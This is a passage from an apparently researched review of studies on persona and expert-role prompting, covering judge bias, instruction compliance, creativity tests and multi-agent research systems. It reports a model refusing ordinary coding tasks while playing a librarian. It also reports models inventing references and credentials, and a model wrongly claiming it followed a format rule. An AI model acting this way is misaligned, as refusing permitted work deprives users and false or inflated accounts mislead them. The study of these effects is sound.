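The question about the carts has one right answer, but many requests to a language model don't. For example, there are many acceptable ways to explain how higher interest rates bring down inflation, some deeper or clearer than others. No program can check such answers against a key, so researchers usually have a second language model, called an LLM judge, score them. Expert roles look more useful by this measure than they did on exam questions, although some of the gain may come from bias in the judge's scoring.

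### The same roles scored for quality and for accuracy

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason tested the same roles on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, using six models. Five had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the sixth was a mixture of eight 7-billion-parameter networks. Eight of the roles were experts, such as a mathematician, a software engineer and a writer. Each role came in three lengths, from a single sentence ("You are a mathematician") to a description of about 150 tokens. They measured quality with MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, and Qwen3-32B scored each answer from 1 to 10. They measured accuracy with MMLU.

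With the longest roles, the judged score rose in five of the eight categories. The largest gains were 0.65 in extraction (pulling facts out of a text) and 0.60 in STEM questions. Reasoning gained 0.40. Coding fell by 0.65, humanities by 0.20 and mathematics by 0.10. On MMLU, the longest roles lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 66.3%, a larger drop than the shortest roles caused.

Hu and colleagues explain the split by when a model learned each skill. In their account, pre-training supplies factual knowledge, while post-training teaches tone, format and how to follow instructions. A role is an instruction, so it strengthens what post-training taught. They suggest that it also puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. They call this a possible explanation and did not test it. It also doesn't easily fit the reasoning results. They count reasoning without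 examples among the skills from pre-training, yet the reasoning score rose, which they attribute to better-structured answers.

In one of their examples, the model was asked to draft an email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a quarterly financial report. Without a role, it wrote a brief, plain request, and the judge gave it 7. When given the role of a professional writer, it added a subject line, a greeting and a list of points for comment, and the judge gave it 9. Hu and colleagues explain the STEM gain similarly, saying that the role adds no new facts but leads the model to use a format closer to what the judge expects.

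These changes seem to describe only one of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B. The figures for reasoning, coding and STEM match that model's separately reported scores exactly. For extraction, however, those scores show a gain of only 0.20, and for humanities a loss of 0.85. Each category has just ten questions, and the margin of error on the coding score with a role is a full point. The average scores of five models give a better idea of the overall effect:

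| Model | MT-Bench, no role | MT-Bench, matching expert | MT-Bench, average of all 12 roles | MMLU, no role | MMLU, matching role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.53 | 7.61 | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.46 | 7.42 | 68.4% | 46.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.16 | 7.36 | 59.8% | 58.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.51 | 6.73 | 6.75 | 53.1% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.73 | 52.6% | 34.4% |

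Mistral did worse with the matching expert in every category. The twelve roles in the fourth column include a critic and a safety monitor as well as the eight experts, and the matching expert did not beat their average by more than 0.04 points on any model. So even where a role raised the judged score, it hardly mattered whether its expertise matched the question.

Lost expertise does not explain the large drop in Llama's MMLU accuracy. On the social science questions, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8% when Llama was given the "matching" role, which was a description of a helpful assistant. A model that had forgotten everything and guessed among the four options would still get about 25%. Hu and colleagues took whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability as its answer, with no written reasoning, so the long description may have changed which letter Llama favoured.

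R1-Llama and R1-Qwen were trained on solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Every role, relevant or not, raised their scores in reasoning, coding and STEM. R1-Qwen's coding score, for example, rose from 5.10 to an average of 6.33 across the twelve roles. Hu and colleagues point out that the DeepSeek-R1 solutions were mostly about these three subjects, and suggest that any long, structured prompt triggers the reasoning the models learned from them. If so, describing a safety monitor would work as well as describing a programmer, and text that assigns no role might work too, though they didn't test this.

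Roles helped with some questions and hurt with others, so a system called PRISM was trained to tell the two apart. PRISM adds a small set of weights that imitates the answers that a role improved, and a switch that turns those weights on or off for each question. With PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B's MT-Bench average rose from 7.56 to 7.76, with no loss on MMLU. For the two reasoning models, the switch left the added weights off for over 97% of questions.

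### More depth and less clarity

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six qualities of each answer on separate five-point scales, without being told which prompt had produced it. Xiao, Liu and colleagues used separate ratings because a single score can hide two changes that cancel out.

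They compared asking the question alone, adding a one-sentence role such as "You are an expert economist", and adding a fuller role prompt from a collection of 38. In the version that worked best, a program shortlisted several of the 38 for each question, and another language model, Gemini Flash, picked one.

| Judge's score (out of 5) | No role | One-sentence role | Fuller role chosen by Gemini |
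|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Reported average | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

Roles led the judge to rate the answers as more expert, but made them harder to read and barely changed their accuracy. The fuller prompts changed both depth and clarity more, but Xiao and colleagues had written them to encourage professional terminology. The one-sentence role, which is closer to a test of the role alone, raised depth by 0.19 points and lowered clarity by 0.18.

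The average was highest with no role, but the difference from the fuller role was not statistically significant, and the simple mean of the six scores is 4.33 for both. The fuller role would rank first for a user who cared more about depth than clarity, but not for one who wanted a plain explanation. Clarity without a role was already so close to the maximum of 5 that a role could hardly have improved it.

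The effect of the role depended somewhat on what the user wanted. About three-quarters of the questions asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs. Answers to these averaged 4.40 with the fuller role and 4.38 with the plain question. When the question asked for an explanation, such as the one about interest rates, the plain question scored higher, at 4.44 against 4.32. Medical questions did better with the fuller role (4.46 against 4.39), while science questions did best without any role. Xiao and colleagues suggest that patients benefit from a specialist's caution and structure, whereas someone trying to understand a mechanism has to read through extra terms and qualifications.

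These differences are at most about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The questions were invented for the test, and only one model answered them. The result is still more relevant than the medical one to someone deciding whether to add "You are an expert physicist" to a physics question, and it gives no reason to add it.

### Roles in requests from real users

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for real requests in which users assigned a role and then asked for something substantial, such as a plan, a program or a professional document. They wrote each request in two versions, with and without the role, and extended both into conversations of up to five exchanges with a simulated user. They tested eight models, including several from 2026.

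Instead of asking for an overall impression, they gave the judge a checklist. A language model wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions for each quality that mattered to the task, working only from the version of the request without the role. The share of items an answer satisfied then became a score:

score = 1 + 4 × (items satisfied / items that apply)

A gain of one point therefore means that an answer satisfied an extra quarter of the items. Expert depth covers matters such as priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases. Completed procedure asks whether a plan or program contains everything it needs. A third score falls when an answer includes specific facts that nothing in the conversation supports, such as statistics or citations. These are the changes when a role was added:

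| Model | Expert depth | Completed procedure | Avoidance of unsupported specifics | Answers obeying every format rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.99 | +0.69 | −0.12 | −24.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.96 | +0.80 | −0.03 | −28.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | +0.51 | +0.05 | −20.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | +0.19 | −0.08 | −29.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.05 | +0.19 | −0.04 | −30.1 points |
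| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −17.0 points |

The other two models, also from the Qwen3.5 family, gained about as much in depth and procedure as the two in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception, gaining no depth from a role and completing procedures slightly less well. Llama's gains in depth and Claude's loss are too small to distinguish from zero.

In a request about sepsis, the gain seems to go beyond style. The user wanted Python code to detect, predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a standard prediction program. With the words "as a data scientist" added, it also dealt with the small number of septic patients in such data and warned that the large amounts of fluid usually given for sepsis can make the brain swell after an injury. The score for depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2. The warning is about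 medicine, though, so it isn't obvious why a data scientist role would prompt it.

In another case, a user asked for a detailed medical case study with references to images. Without a role, the model refused, partly because the images didn't exist. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the case study, including measurements from scans, a journal reference with no source in the conversation and the signature of a "Dr. A. Vance", presented as a department chief at a medical centre. Its scores for depth and procedure rose from 1.0 to 5.0, while its score for avoiding unsupported specifics fell from 5.0 to 2.6. The role got the model to attempt the task, but the invented details counted toward the higher scores along with the rest of the answer. Refusals like this one would raise the average benefit of a role even if reasoning didn't improve, but Ji and colleagues don't report how many there were.

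Among 321 answers that the largest Qwen model wrote with a role and that failed the check for unsupported specifics, a third of the failures were statistics and a quarter were names of people or institutions. The judge looked nothing up, so some of these details may have been true. Still, when it directly compared answers written with and without a role on this point, it chose the one with a role in only 22% to 36% of cases, depending on the model. Readers may not notice this problem because they can easily mistake an exact percentage for expertise.

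### How much of the gain is length

Roles make answers longer, and a longer answer can satisfy more items on a checklist simply because it includes more material. Ji and colleagues tested this on the four Qwen models, whose answers grew most. They first compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, then separately used all the pairs and adjusted statistically for length.

| Change with a role, Qwen models | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | After adjustment for length |
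|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.97 | +0.46 | +0.36 |
| Completed procedure | +0.69 | +0.23 | +0.21 |
| Avoidance of unsupported specifics | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

More than half of the gain in depth and about two-thirds of the gain in procedure are associated with longer answers. The remaining gains are still significant. The increase in unsupported specifics disappears after controlling for length, so a role seems to cause it by making the model write more. Ji and colleagues are right not to dismiss the gains associated with length, because the role caused the extra text and some of it may be useful. But a user could get those gains by asking for a more detailed answer.

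The size of the gain also depends on the judge. The main judge was Qwen3.5-397B, which was also one of the models under test. Ji and colleagues had three other judges score 200 pairs of Qwen's answers with the same checklists. All four judges scored procedure higher with the role, by 0.49 to 0.63 points. Three scored depth higher by 0.28 to 0.37 points, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored it only 0.05 points higher.

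The judge models' scores conflicted on whether the role made the content more correct. Scores from Qwen and Gemini rose slightly, by 0.08 and 0.02, while those from GPT-5.4 and Claude fell by 0.07 and 0.15. Because the direction of the effect depends on the judge, these scores are not evidence of better reasoning. The disagreement is also a reason for caution about the steady accuracy scores from Xiao and colleagues, who used Claude Haiku 4.5 as their only judge, without an answer key.

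### Broken instructions

A program, rather than a judge, scored the last column of the earlier table. Ji and colleagues added one to three rules to each request, such as writing exactly eight sentences, using no commas or ending with a set phrase. The rules were the same with and without a role, and the program checked whether each answer obeyed all of them. In every model, adding a role lowered the share of answers that did by 17 to 30 percentage points. For Gemini 3 Flash, it fell from 89% to 60%. Adjusting for length barely changed the effect.

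One user asked for a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, that would find mentions of a 13th month's salary in German, and told the model to use no commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. As an "analyst", it also introduced the pattern, explained its parts and added a note on how to use it. In the note, it stated that the pattern contained no commas, as instructed. The pattern did follow the rule, but the text around it contained four commas.

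Compliance fell most for rules about the body of the text, such as required words and length limits, while models usually still supplied a title or section labels. This fits the idea that a role brings a typical way of answering that competes with the user's instructions. The drop is surprisingly large for a few added words, and other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on its exact size. Still, it is the most consistent result in the paper, and it is evidence against using an expert role.

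### The librarian and the programming tasks

Code can be written in many styles, but a test can check whether it works. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) used this to separate style from correctness. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks and ran each task five times with each of four system prompts, for 480 answers in all. One prompt assigned no role. The others were biographies, several paragraphs long, of a thorough engineer called Maya, a minimalist engineer called Ron, and a research librarian called Linnea.

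| Role | Opus 4.8, tests passed | Opus 4.8, change in length | GPT-5.5, tests passed | GPT-5.5, change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | | 97% | |
| Maya, thorough engineer | 87% | +16% | 96% | −3% |
| Ron, minimalist engineer | 90% | −30% | 96% | −25% |
| Linnea, research librarian | 67% | −20% | 95% | −9% |

Neither engineer role improved the code of either model. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because both models passed nearly all the tests without a role and had little room to improve. The roles did change the style. Opus wrote more as Maya and much less as Ron. But Ron is described in his biography as usually writing shorter code than his teammates, and the model might have treated that as a request for short code without inferring what sort of person Ron is.

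Linnea's biography doesn't mention code or tell the model to decline anything. Salomon and colleagues included it as a control for the length of the other two biographies. Yet in 55 of 60 answers Opus warned the user that it wasn't qualified, for example with "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer", and in 12 it wrote no code at all. If the refusals were spread evenly over the tasks, they account for about 18 of the 25 points that Opus lost. GPT-5.5, given the same biography, never mentioned being a librarian and wrote the code.

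The simulator framing predicts what Opus did. A librarian asked for a sorting program might well say that it isn't her job, so a model writing as her would say so too, even if it could write the program. The framing doesn't predict what GPT-5.5 did, unless that model's post-training makes the Assistant character much harder to replace. Salomon and colleagues mention several possible reasons for the difference but can't tell which is right.

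They registered most of the analysis in advance, but decided to count warnings and refusals only after noticing them. The study also used only twelve tasks, and in a stricter analysis that treats the task as the unit, the two models no longer differ significantly in how roles affect correctness (p = 0.12). The 12 refusals are hard to dismiss, but nobody yet knows how many other roles or models would produce them.

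### What an LLM judge rewards

Expert roles show no benefit in tests that automatically check whether answers follow format rules or code works. The gains appear only when judges rate the answers. Roles could be improving qualities that only a judge can assess, but the gains could also come from judges' known weaknesses, which favour the kind of text an expert role produces.

An answer's length can affect how judges rate it. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogues, reports a bias towards longer responses of 17.3% among LLM judges and 12.9% among human judges. Formatting can also affect LLM judges' choices. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human readers on 30 pairs of answers, in which one answer used headings, lists and similar markup and the other was plain prose. Four of the LLM judges chose the formatted answer 17 to 40 percentage points more often than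 the people did.

Signs of authority can also sway judges. *BiasScope* (2026) describes judges that rely too heavily on cited literature or on phrases such as "studies show" and neglect whether the content is right. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that judges reward a confident, authoritative tone even when the answer is wrong. Using human readers instead would not reliably solve this problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed people as well as models. The invented journal reference in the medical case study could impress both.

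Hu and colleagues found the problem in their own system, where each model at first scored its answers one at a time, with and without a role. Mistral-7B preferred its answers as a mathematician in 68 of 100 comparisons. But on the MT-Bench maths questions, the outside judge gave Mistral 9.05 without the role and 6.10 with it. One question asked for the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice. Without the role, Mistral correctly answered 35/36, but as a mathematician it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one. The two scoring methods were used on different questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but Hu and colleagues concluded that Mistral was rewarding long, step-by-step answers whether or not they were correct. They switched to showing the model both answers together, in both orders, and counted a win for the role only if it won both times.

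Showing the answers in both orders doesn't remove a preference for technical language, because the wording is the same in either position. A better check would be to have a model rewrite the plain answer in a specialist's vocabulary without adding any facts. If the rewritten answer scored as high as the one written with a role, the role would have contributed only expert-sounding wording. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a similar test on scientific papers. LLM reviewers gave human-written papers higher scores after a language model polished the wording but kept the content. The polishing also made the wording more varied and complex. The same reviewers favoured papers written by language models even though those papers were shorter, so length isn't the only thing that can mislead a judge.

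Of these studies, Ji and colleagues' had the best safeguards, since its checklists covered particular content and some of the gain remained when the answers were equally long. Three people also scored 100 pairs of answers without knowing which came from a role. They agreed with the judge about as often as with each other, and particularly closely on expert depth. But they used the same checklists, which a language model had written, and Ji and colleagues don't describe the scorers as experts in the subjects. Their agreement shows that the judge applied the checklists much as a person would, but not whether an experienced doctor would prefer the answer or find a dangerous mistake in it.

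### Experts as judges

Human experts grade language models' answers most often in medicine, but few medical studies isolate the effect of the role. *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots* reviews three studies that examined roles. In one, prompts phrased as if by a health professional generally led to advice closer to clinical guidelines than prompts phrased as if by a patient, except on nutrition, where the reverse was true. In another, no single role among a psychiatrist, a psychoanalyst and a wellness coach did best consistently, and extreme roles sometimes led to unsafe advice. In the third, expert roles such as a nutritionist generally gave better answers than a non-expert role. As the review describes them, all three studies compared one role or style of prompt with another, so they don't show whether an expert role gives better answers than no role.

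An expert role has produced a clear gain in at least one medical field, though on questions that guidelines answer. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* cites a test on when dental patients need antibiotics to prevent a heart infection. A brief expert role raised accuracy across seven models from 83.6% to 90.0%.

The glaucoma test in *Performance of a Small Language Model Versus a Large Language Model* has nearly the design needed to show how an expert role changes open-ended answers. Two language models answered 35 common patient questions. The researchers removed the formatting and shuffled the answers so that the three ophthalmologists grading them couldn't tell which model had written which. But every prompt began with "Act as a glaucoma specialist", because the aim was to compare the models. To test the role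 as well, the researchers would have had to ask the same questions again without that sentence.

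## Scientist roles in creativity tests and research systems

People who ask a language model to act as a scientist often want new ideas, which can't be scored against an answer key. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, a review by Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), reports that telling a model to "act as a scientist" can significantly raise its originality on psychometric creativity tests, which psychologists designed for people. The review cites one experiment for this claim, from *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024). The model in that experiment played a scientist, but its tasks were about everyday objects and imaginary situations.

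### A scientist asked about bricks and talking animals

Zhao and colleagues adapted the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which date from the 1960s. They chose seven kinds of verbal task and had GPT-4 write 100 questions for each, which people then checked. The tasks include listing unusual uses for a common object such as a brick, working out what would follow if animals could talk, describing what one would do after waking up able to fly, and telling a story called "The Invisible Elephant".

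GPT-4 also scored the answers, giving up to 5 points for each of four qualities:

- fluency, the number of relevant ideas;
- flexibility, the range of categories the ideas come from;
- originality, how unusual the ideas are;
- elaboration, how much detail they contain.

Zhao and colleagues tested the creativity of GPT-3.5 and five open models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen families. The models generally scored highest for elaboration and lowest for originality. In the role experiment, the system prompt gave the model one of six roles: engineer, farmer, merchant, scientist, artist or primary school pupil. The scientist scored highest on fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The other five roles lowered fluency and flexibility but significantly raised originality. Zhao and colleagues think the scientist's lead reflects a link between knowledge, education and creativity.

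Shahhosseini and colleagues report an average originality score of 3.78 without a role and 4.23 for a natural scientist, a gain of 0.45. But what they call generic roles scored about 4.1, so roughly 70% of the gain came from having any role. A prompt that described a creative answer without assigning a role scored 4.05. They also average the other three qualities into a single score for value, which was 4.62 for the scientist. They use two baselines for value, 4.46 in one comparison and 4.68 in another, so these figures don't show whether the scientist role raised or lowered it.

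Even the gain in originality is uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues don't name the model that played the roles when they describe the role experiment. In their main results, with no role, GPT-3.5 averaged 4.24 for originality over the seven tasks and Qwen averaged 3.37. The average over all six models is about 3.8, which matches the baseline of 3.78, but that baseline is the right comparison only if all six models played the roles. If only GPT-3.5 played them, as it did in a separate experiment on collaboration, the scientist role's score of 4.23 would be no improvement. Zhao and colleagues do report a significant rise, so some gain is likely, but originality varied more with the choice of model than with the role.

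Their check on GPT-4's scoring is also flawed. They had 20 people make 84 comparisons between two answers to the same question, and reported a rank correlation of 0.56 between the human judgements and GPT-4's. But they built the human scores from GPT-4's own, giving the answer people preferred in each pair the higher of GPT-4's two scores. If GPT-4 gave one pair 2 and 3 and another pair 4 and 5, people could swap the scores within a pair but couldn't move the first pair above the second. People choosing at random would therefore also have produced a positive correlation.

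### Whether a creativity score measures reasoning

The Torrance tasks encourage divergent thinking, which means producing many different answers to an open question. Reasoning about the colliding carts is convergent, since it has to end at one answer. Some Torrance tasks also call for reasoning, such as working out what would follow if animals could talk. But the four scores reward a model for listing many varied, unusual and detailed effects, and none directly measures whether those effects would really follow.

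Two of the scores, fluency and flexibility, are also a poor fit for language models. *LLM Discussion* (2024) uses the same four qualities to score groups of models that discuss a problem in different roles, but it describes these two as less indicative of creativity in models than in people. A model can easily produce a list of 30 uses for a brick, which would be difficult for a person.

Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, asked whether creativity tests made for people predict what models achieve elsewhere. They used word tests, not the Torrance tasks, so their results bear on Zhao's experiment only indirectly. In the best known of these tests, the Divergent Association Task, the model names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers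 that places words with similar uses close together, and computes:

score = 100 × average over all pairs of words of (1 − cosine similarity)

Two words with nearly the same use have a cosine similarity close to 1, so that pair adds almost nothing to the score. People average 78.4 on this test and language models 81.1. Schapiro and colleagues also wrote a simple program that picks words by their distances, and it scored 94.1. A high score therefore doesn't require anything most people would call creativity. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the models, but it kept reusing one good set of distant words, with "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists.

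The word test closest to a reasoning question is the Remote Associates Test, which has one correct answer per item. Given "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", the model should answer "cheese". Models that scored higher on this test also tended to score higher on creative writing, but the correlation was no longer significant once Schapiro and colleagues controlled for the models' general capability. They conclude that the test mostly measures general capability.

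Models that scored higher on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro tended to give less varied answers when asked the same open question repeatedly in one benchmark (a correlation of −0.59). The correlation was −0.32 on a second benchmark, which also takes the quality of the answers into account. On a benchmark of scientific ideas, the fairly small QwQ-32B-preview beat much larger models for originality, although it was weaker on tests of knowledge. So if a scientist role makes a model's ideas more unusual, that doesn't show that the model reasons better.

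The tests aren't very informative about people either. One of the seven tasks in Zhao's experiment was naming unusual uses of an object. Schapiro and colleagues cite analyses of many studies in which people's scores on this task correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with their self-reported creative achievements.

### Personas in teams, with people as raters

In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used human raters instead of a language model. They gave six problems to human teams and to teams of three or six copies of a language model that discussed each problem together. Four problems were realistic, such as plastic waste and staff turnover, and two were deliberately strange. Five people rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing where each came from. The creativity score was the product of the two ratings, so an idea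 had to be both new and useful to score well.

The model teams averaged 0.297 for creativity and the human teams 0.151. One comparison within the experiment concerned personas. Teams of GPT-4.1 worked with no personas, with the same persona for all members or with different ones:

| GPT-4.1 teams | Novelty | Usefulness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personas | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.269 |
| Same persona | 0.461 | 0.587 | 0.258 |
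| Different personas | 0.480 | 0.585 | 0.267 |

Compared with no personas, different personas lowered novelty by 11% and raised usefulness by 10%. Both changes were far too large to be luck, but they cancelled out when the ratings were multiplied to measure creativity, and the remaining difference could easily be luck. Adding the average ratings instead gives a similar result, with totals of 1.075 without personas and 1.065 with different ones. The published statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 0.01 on the difference in creativity, so different personas could have raised creativity by 3 or 4% at most.

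The rules for the discussion mattered much more than the assigned roles, which had almost no effect on GPT-4.1's score. When the members of a GPT-4.1 team generated and rated ideas without discussing them, the team scored 0.212. When they repeatedly proposed one new idea and compared it with the existing ones, the score rose to 0.308, a gain of over 40%. The effects of the discussion rules remained significant after Hu and colleagues controlled for the number of tokens, so the discussions didn't help only because the models wrote more text.

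On novelty, this contradicts Zhao's experiment, in which every role raised originality. GPT-4 scored one experiment and people scored the other. The models were also about two years apart, and GPT-4.1 may have had less room to become more original. The human ratings are better evidence because the raters weren't language models and didn't know the source of each idea. However, the ratings apply to personas in general, not specifically to the scientist role.

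Under the simulator framing, personas may reduce novelty because a model writing as a particular kind of person proposes what such a person would usually propose, which tends to be sensible and familiar. The human teams scored only 0.309 for novelty but 0.569 for usefulness, and personas moved GPT-4.1's ideas some way towards that pattern. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could do so by checking whether ideas written with a persona resemble those of people who have that background.

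### Specialists in a research dialogue

*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (Ueda, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) used a research task, unlike those experiments. GPT-4o mini had to come up with research ideas on seven topics in artificial intelligence, such as bias, safety and mathematics. The model read ten related papers, proposed five ideas, criticised them and then revised them. In some runs, Ueda and colleagues gave either the critic or the proposer a speciality, such as "Physics-AI" or "Psychology-AI".

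The researchers measured the quality of the ideas and how many remained after a program had removed near-duplicates. To assess quality, GPT-4 compared the ideas with those from the basic arrangement, in which one model criticised its own work once. If a new arrangement is no better than the basic one, it should supply half of the ten highest-ranked ideas.

| Arrangement | Distinct ideas | Share of GPT-4's top ten |
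|---|---|---|
| No critique | 69% | |
| One round of self-critique (basic) | 77% | |
| Specialist critic | 76% | 55% |
| Specialist proposer | 81% | 45% |
| Three critics, no specialities | 80% | 41% |
| Three rounds of self-critique | 85% | 52% |

Giving the proposer a speciality increased the diversity of the ideas by 4 percentage points, but three rounds of self-critique without specialities increased it by twice as much. The duplicate-detection program may also have overstated the effect of a speciality. It automatically compared the meaning of the texts, so it could classify a familiar idea as new if a "Physics-AI" described it in terms of energy and phase transitions.

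The evidence on quality is weaker. The top ten ideas for each of seven topics fill 70 places. If a coin toss decided each place, shares between 38% and 62% would often occur by chance, and all the shares in the table fall within that range. Ueda and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more varied critics make the final proposals more feasible. Their tournament doesn't support a claim about feasibility specifically, because GPT-4 only chose the better idea in each pair and the results include no separate feasibility score. They had no human ratings and call a small human evaluation an important next step.

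They also didn't test removing roles altogether. Whenever one participant was a specialist, the others had the standard "AI researcher" role, which is also a kind of scientist role. So although the experiment can show the effect of adding a physicist, it can't show whether the model needed to be told that it was a researcher.

More diverse ideas can still be useful because they raise the chance that at least one is good, just as more attempts raise pass@k, but only if the reader can recognise the good ones. If giving the model a speciality makes its ideas more varied but no better, the reader has to do all the selecting.

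### Systems that run research

Larger systems use models for several stages of research. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments up to June 2026, reports that The AI Scientist wrote complete research papers for about $15 each and that another system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. A third, ARIS, ran more than 20 experiments overnight, removed claims that the results didn't support, and raised a draft's review score from 5.0 to 7.5 over several rounds of revision.

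Some systems divide the work among models that act as members of a research community. Ueda and colleagues describe VirSci, in which different "virtual scientists" refine proposals together and produce better ones than a single model does. They also cite Google's AI co-scientist, which generated biomedical hypotheses that researchers tested in the laboratory.

As with the software roles in MetaGPT, the success of a team of virtual scientists doesn't show that the scientist role helped. The team also has several participants, a discussion and usually more computation than a single model, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the roles from that of the discussion. Systems that search the literature or run experiments have even more possible causes of success.

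Researchers can separate the causes with an ablation, a test in which they remove one part of a system and keep the rest. Suppose a system solves 40 of 100 research problems, but only 22 without its tools, 29 without the rounds of criticism, and 39 without the sentences that call its members scientists. The tools and the criticism would then account for most of its success, and the roles for little or nothing. For a fair comparison, each version would need the same amount of computation.

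Roles in such systems often assign a task as well as an identity, which makes the effect of the identity hard to isolate, as with expert roles that name a question's topic. "You are a critical reviewer" directs the model to look for faults, so it should be compared with an instruction to find faults in the draft that doesn't mention a reviewer. Likewise, a chemist role that comes with access to a chemistry database should be compared with access to the same database without the role.

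In one experiment, a single model, ChatGPT-4, played a scientist in a virtual laboratory and received a biological problem of Nobel Prize standard, according to emlyon business school's *Could generative AI make a genuine scientific breakthrough*. It had to propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and revise ideas that the results didn't support. The experiment examined how the model worked as well as what it found. *Does GenAI lack human creativity to achieve scientific discovery?*, which appears to discuss the same experiment, describes the laboratory as a partly automated simulation of molecular genetics.

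ChatGPT-4 could suggest ideas and plan experiments, but its discoveries were incremental and it did not arrive at truly original hypotheses. It was also consistently overconfident, which gave the impression of a fully successful discovery. The scientist role wasn't enough to make this model do original science. The role may have contributed to the overconfidence, as any expert role might, but testing that would require repeating the experiment without it. ChatGPT-4 is also several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can discover.

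### The model and the program around it

A research system consists of a language model and a program that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and who checks its work. After reviewing many systems, Kong and colleagues conclude that how the work is arranged, how sources are tracked and how feedback is designed seem to matter as much as the size of the model, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. They also find that systems produce plausible results faster than they can verify them. Ideas that look promising often turn out weaker once someone implements them, and code can run without errors while carrying out the wrong method.

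Hu and colleagues measured the contributions of model choice and discussion rules, but for creativity rather than reasoning. They represented each turn of a discussion as a point in a space of meanings, so that a whole discussion became a path. Using regression, they found that the choice of model and the rules together predicted 26.8% of the variation between paths on average.

The rules accounted for 40.6% of the variation in how far a discussion moved from its starting ideas, compared with only 2.7% for the model. The model had more influence on how smoothly each turn followed from the last, accounting for 31.4% of the variation compared with 11.4% for the rules. In Hu and colleagues' analysis of how creative the final ideas were, the shape of the discussion and the problem itself predicted 17.6% of the variation. Adding the model raised this to 22.3%, and adding the rules raised it to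 24.4%.

These last figures don't mean that the model matters twice as much as the rules, because the shape of the discussion already reflects both, and part of their influence is therefore in the first 17.6%. Any influence that the model and the rules share is also counted under whichever enters the calculation first. About three-quarters of the variation remains unexplained, some of it presumably because people disagree about which ideas are creative.

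The effect of the discussion rules also depends on the model. For GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, creativity varied by 0.096 between the best and worst rules. For o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, it varied by 0.038 at a low reasoning setting and by 0.023 at a high one. At the high setting, o3 scored between 0.322 and 0.345 under every set of rules, above GPT-4.1's best. Hu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may already do internally some of the deliberation that a discussion would provide.

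## Weak characters and the effect of reasoning training

If a role prompt works by choosing a character, a weak character should make a model's answers worse. This drop should be easier to detect than any gain from an expert role, because a capable assistant's performance can fall further than it can rise.

### Children at the slot machines

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, had a language model play a gambling game, the two-armed bandit, as people of different ages. The game has two slot machines with different average payouts, which the player doesn't know. The player has only ten turns, so testing the machine that looks worse leaves fewer turns for the one that looks better. A player who chose at random would win nothing on average.

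The model was Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023. Each prompt listed the earlier choices and payouts and included "If you were a", followed by a character aged 2, 4, 7, 13 or 20. Vicuna replied only with "1" or "2" and played about 12,000 games at each age. It won less as a 2- or 4-year-old than as a 13- or 20-year-old. In a second analysis with more ages, winnings rose with the character's age up to 20 and didn't change significantly between 20 and 60.

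To see how the strategy changed, Salewski and colleagues fitted this formula to the choices:

P(machine 1) = Φ(β₁V + β₂U)

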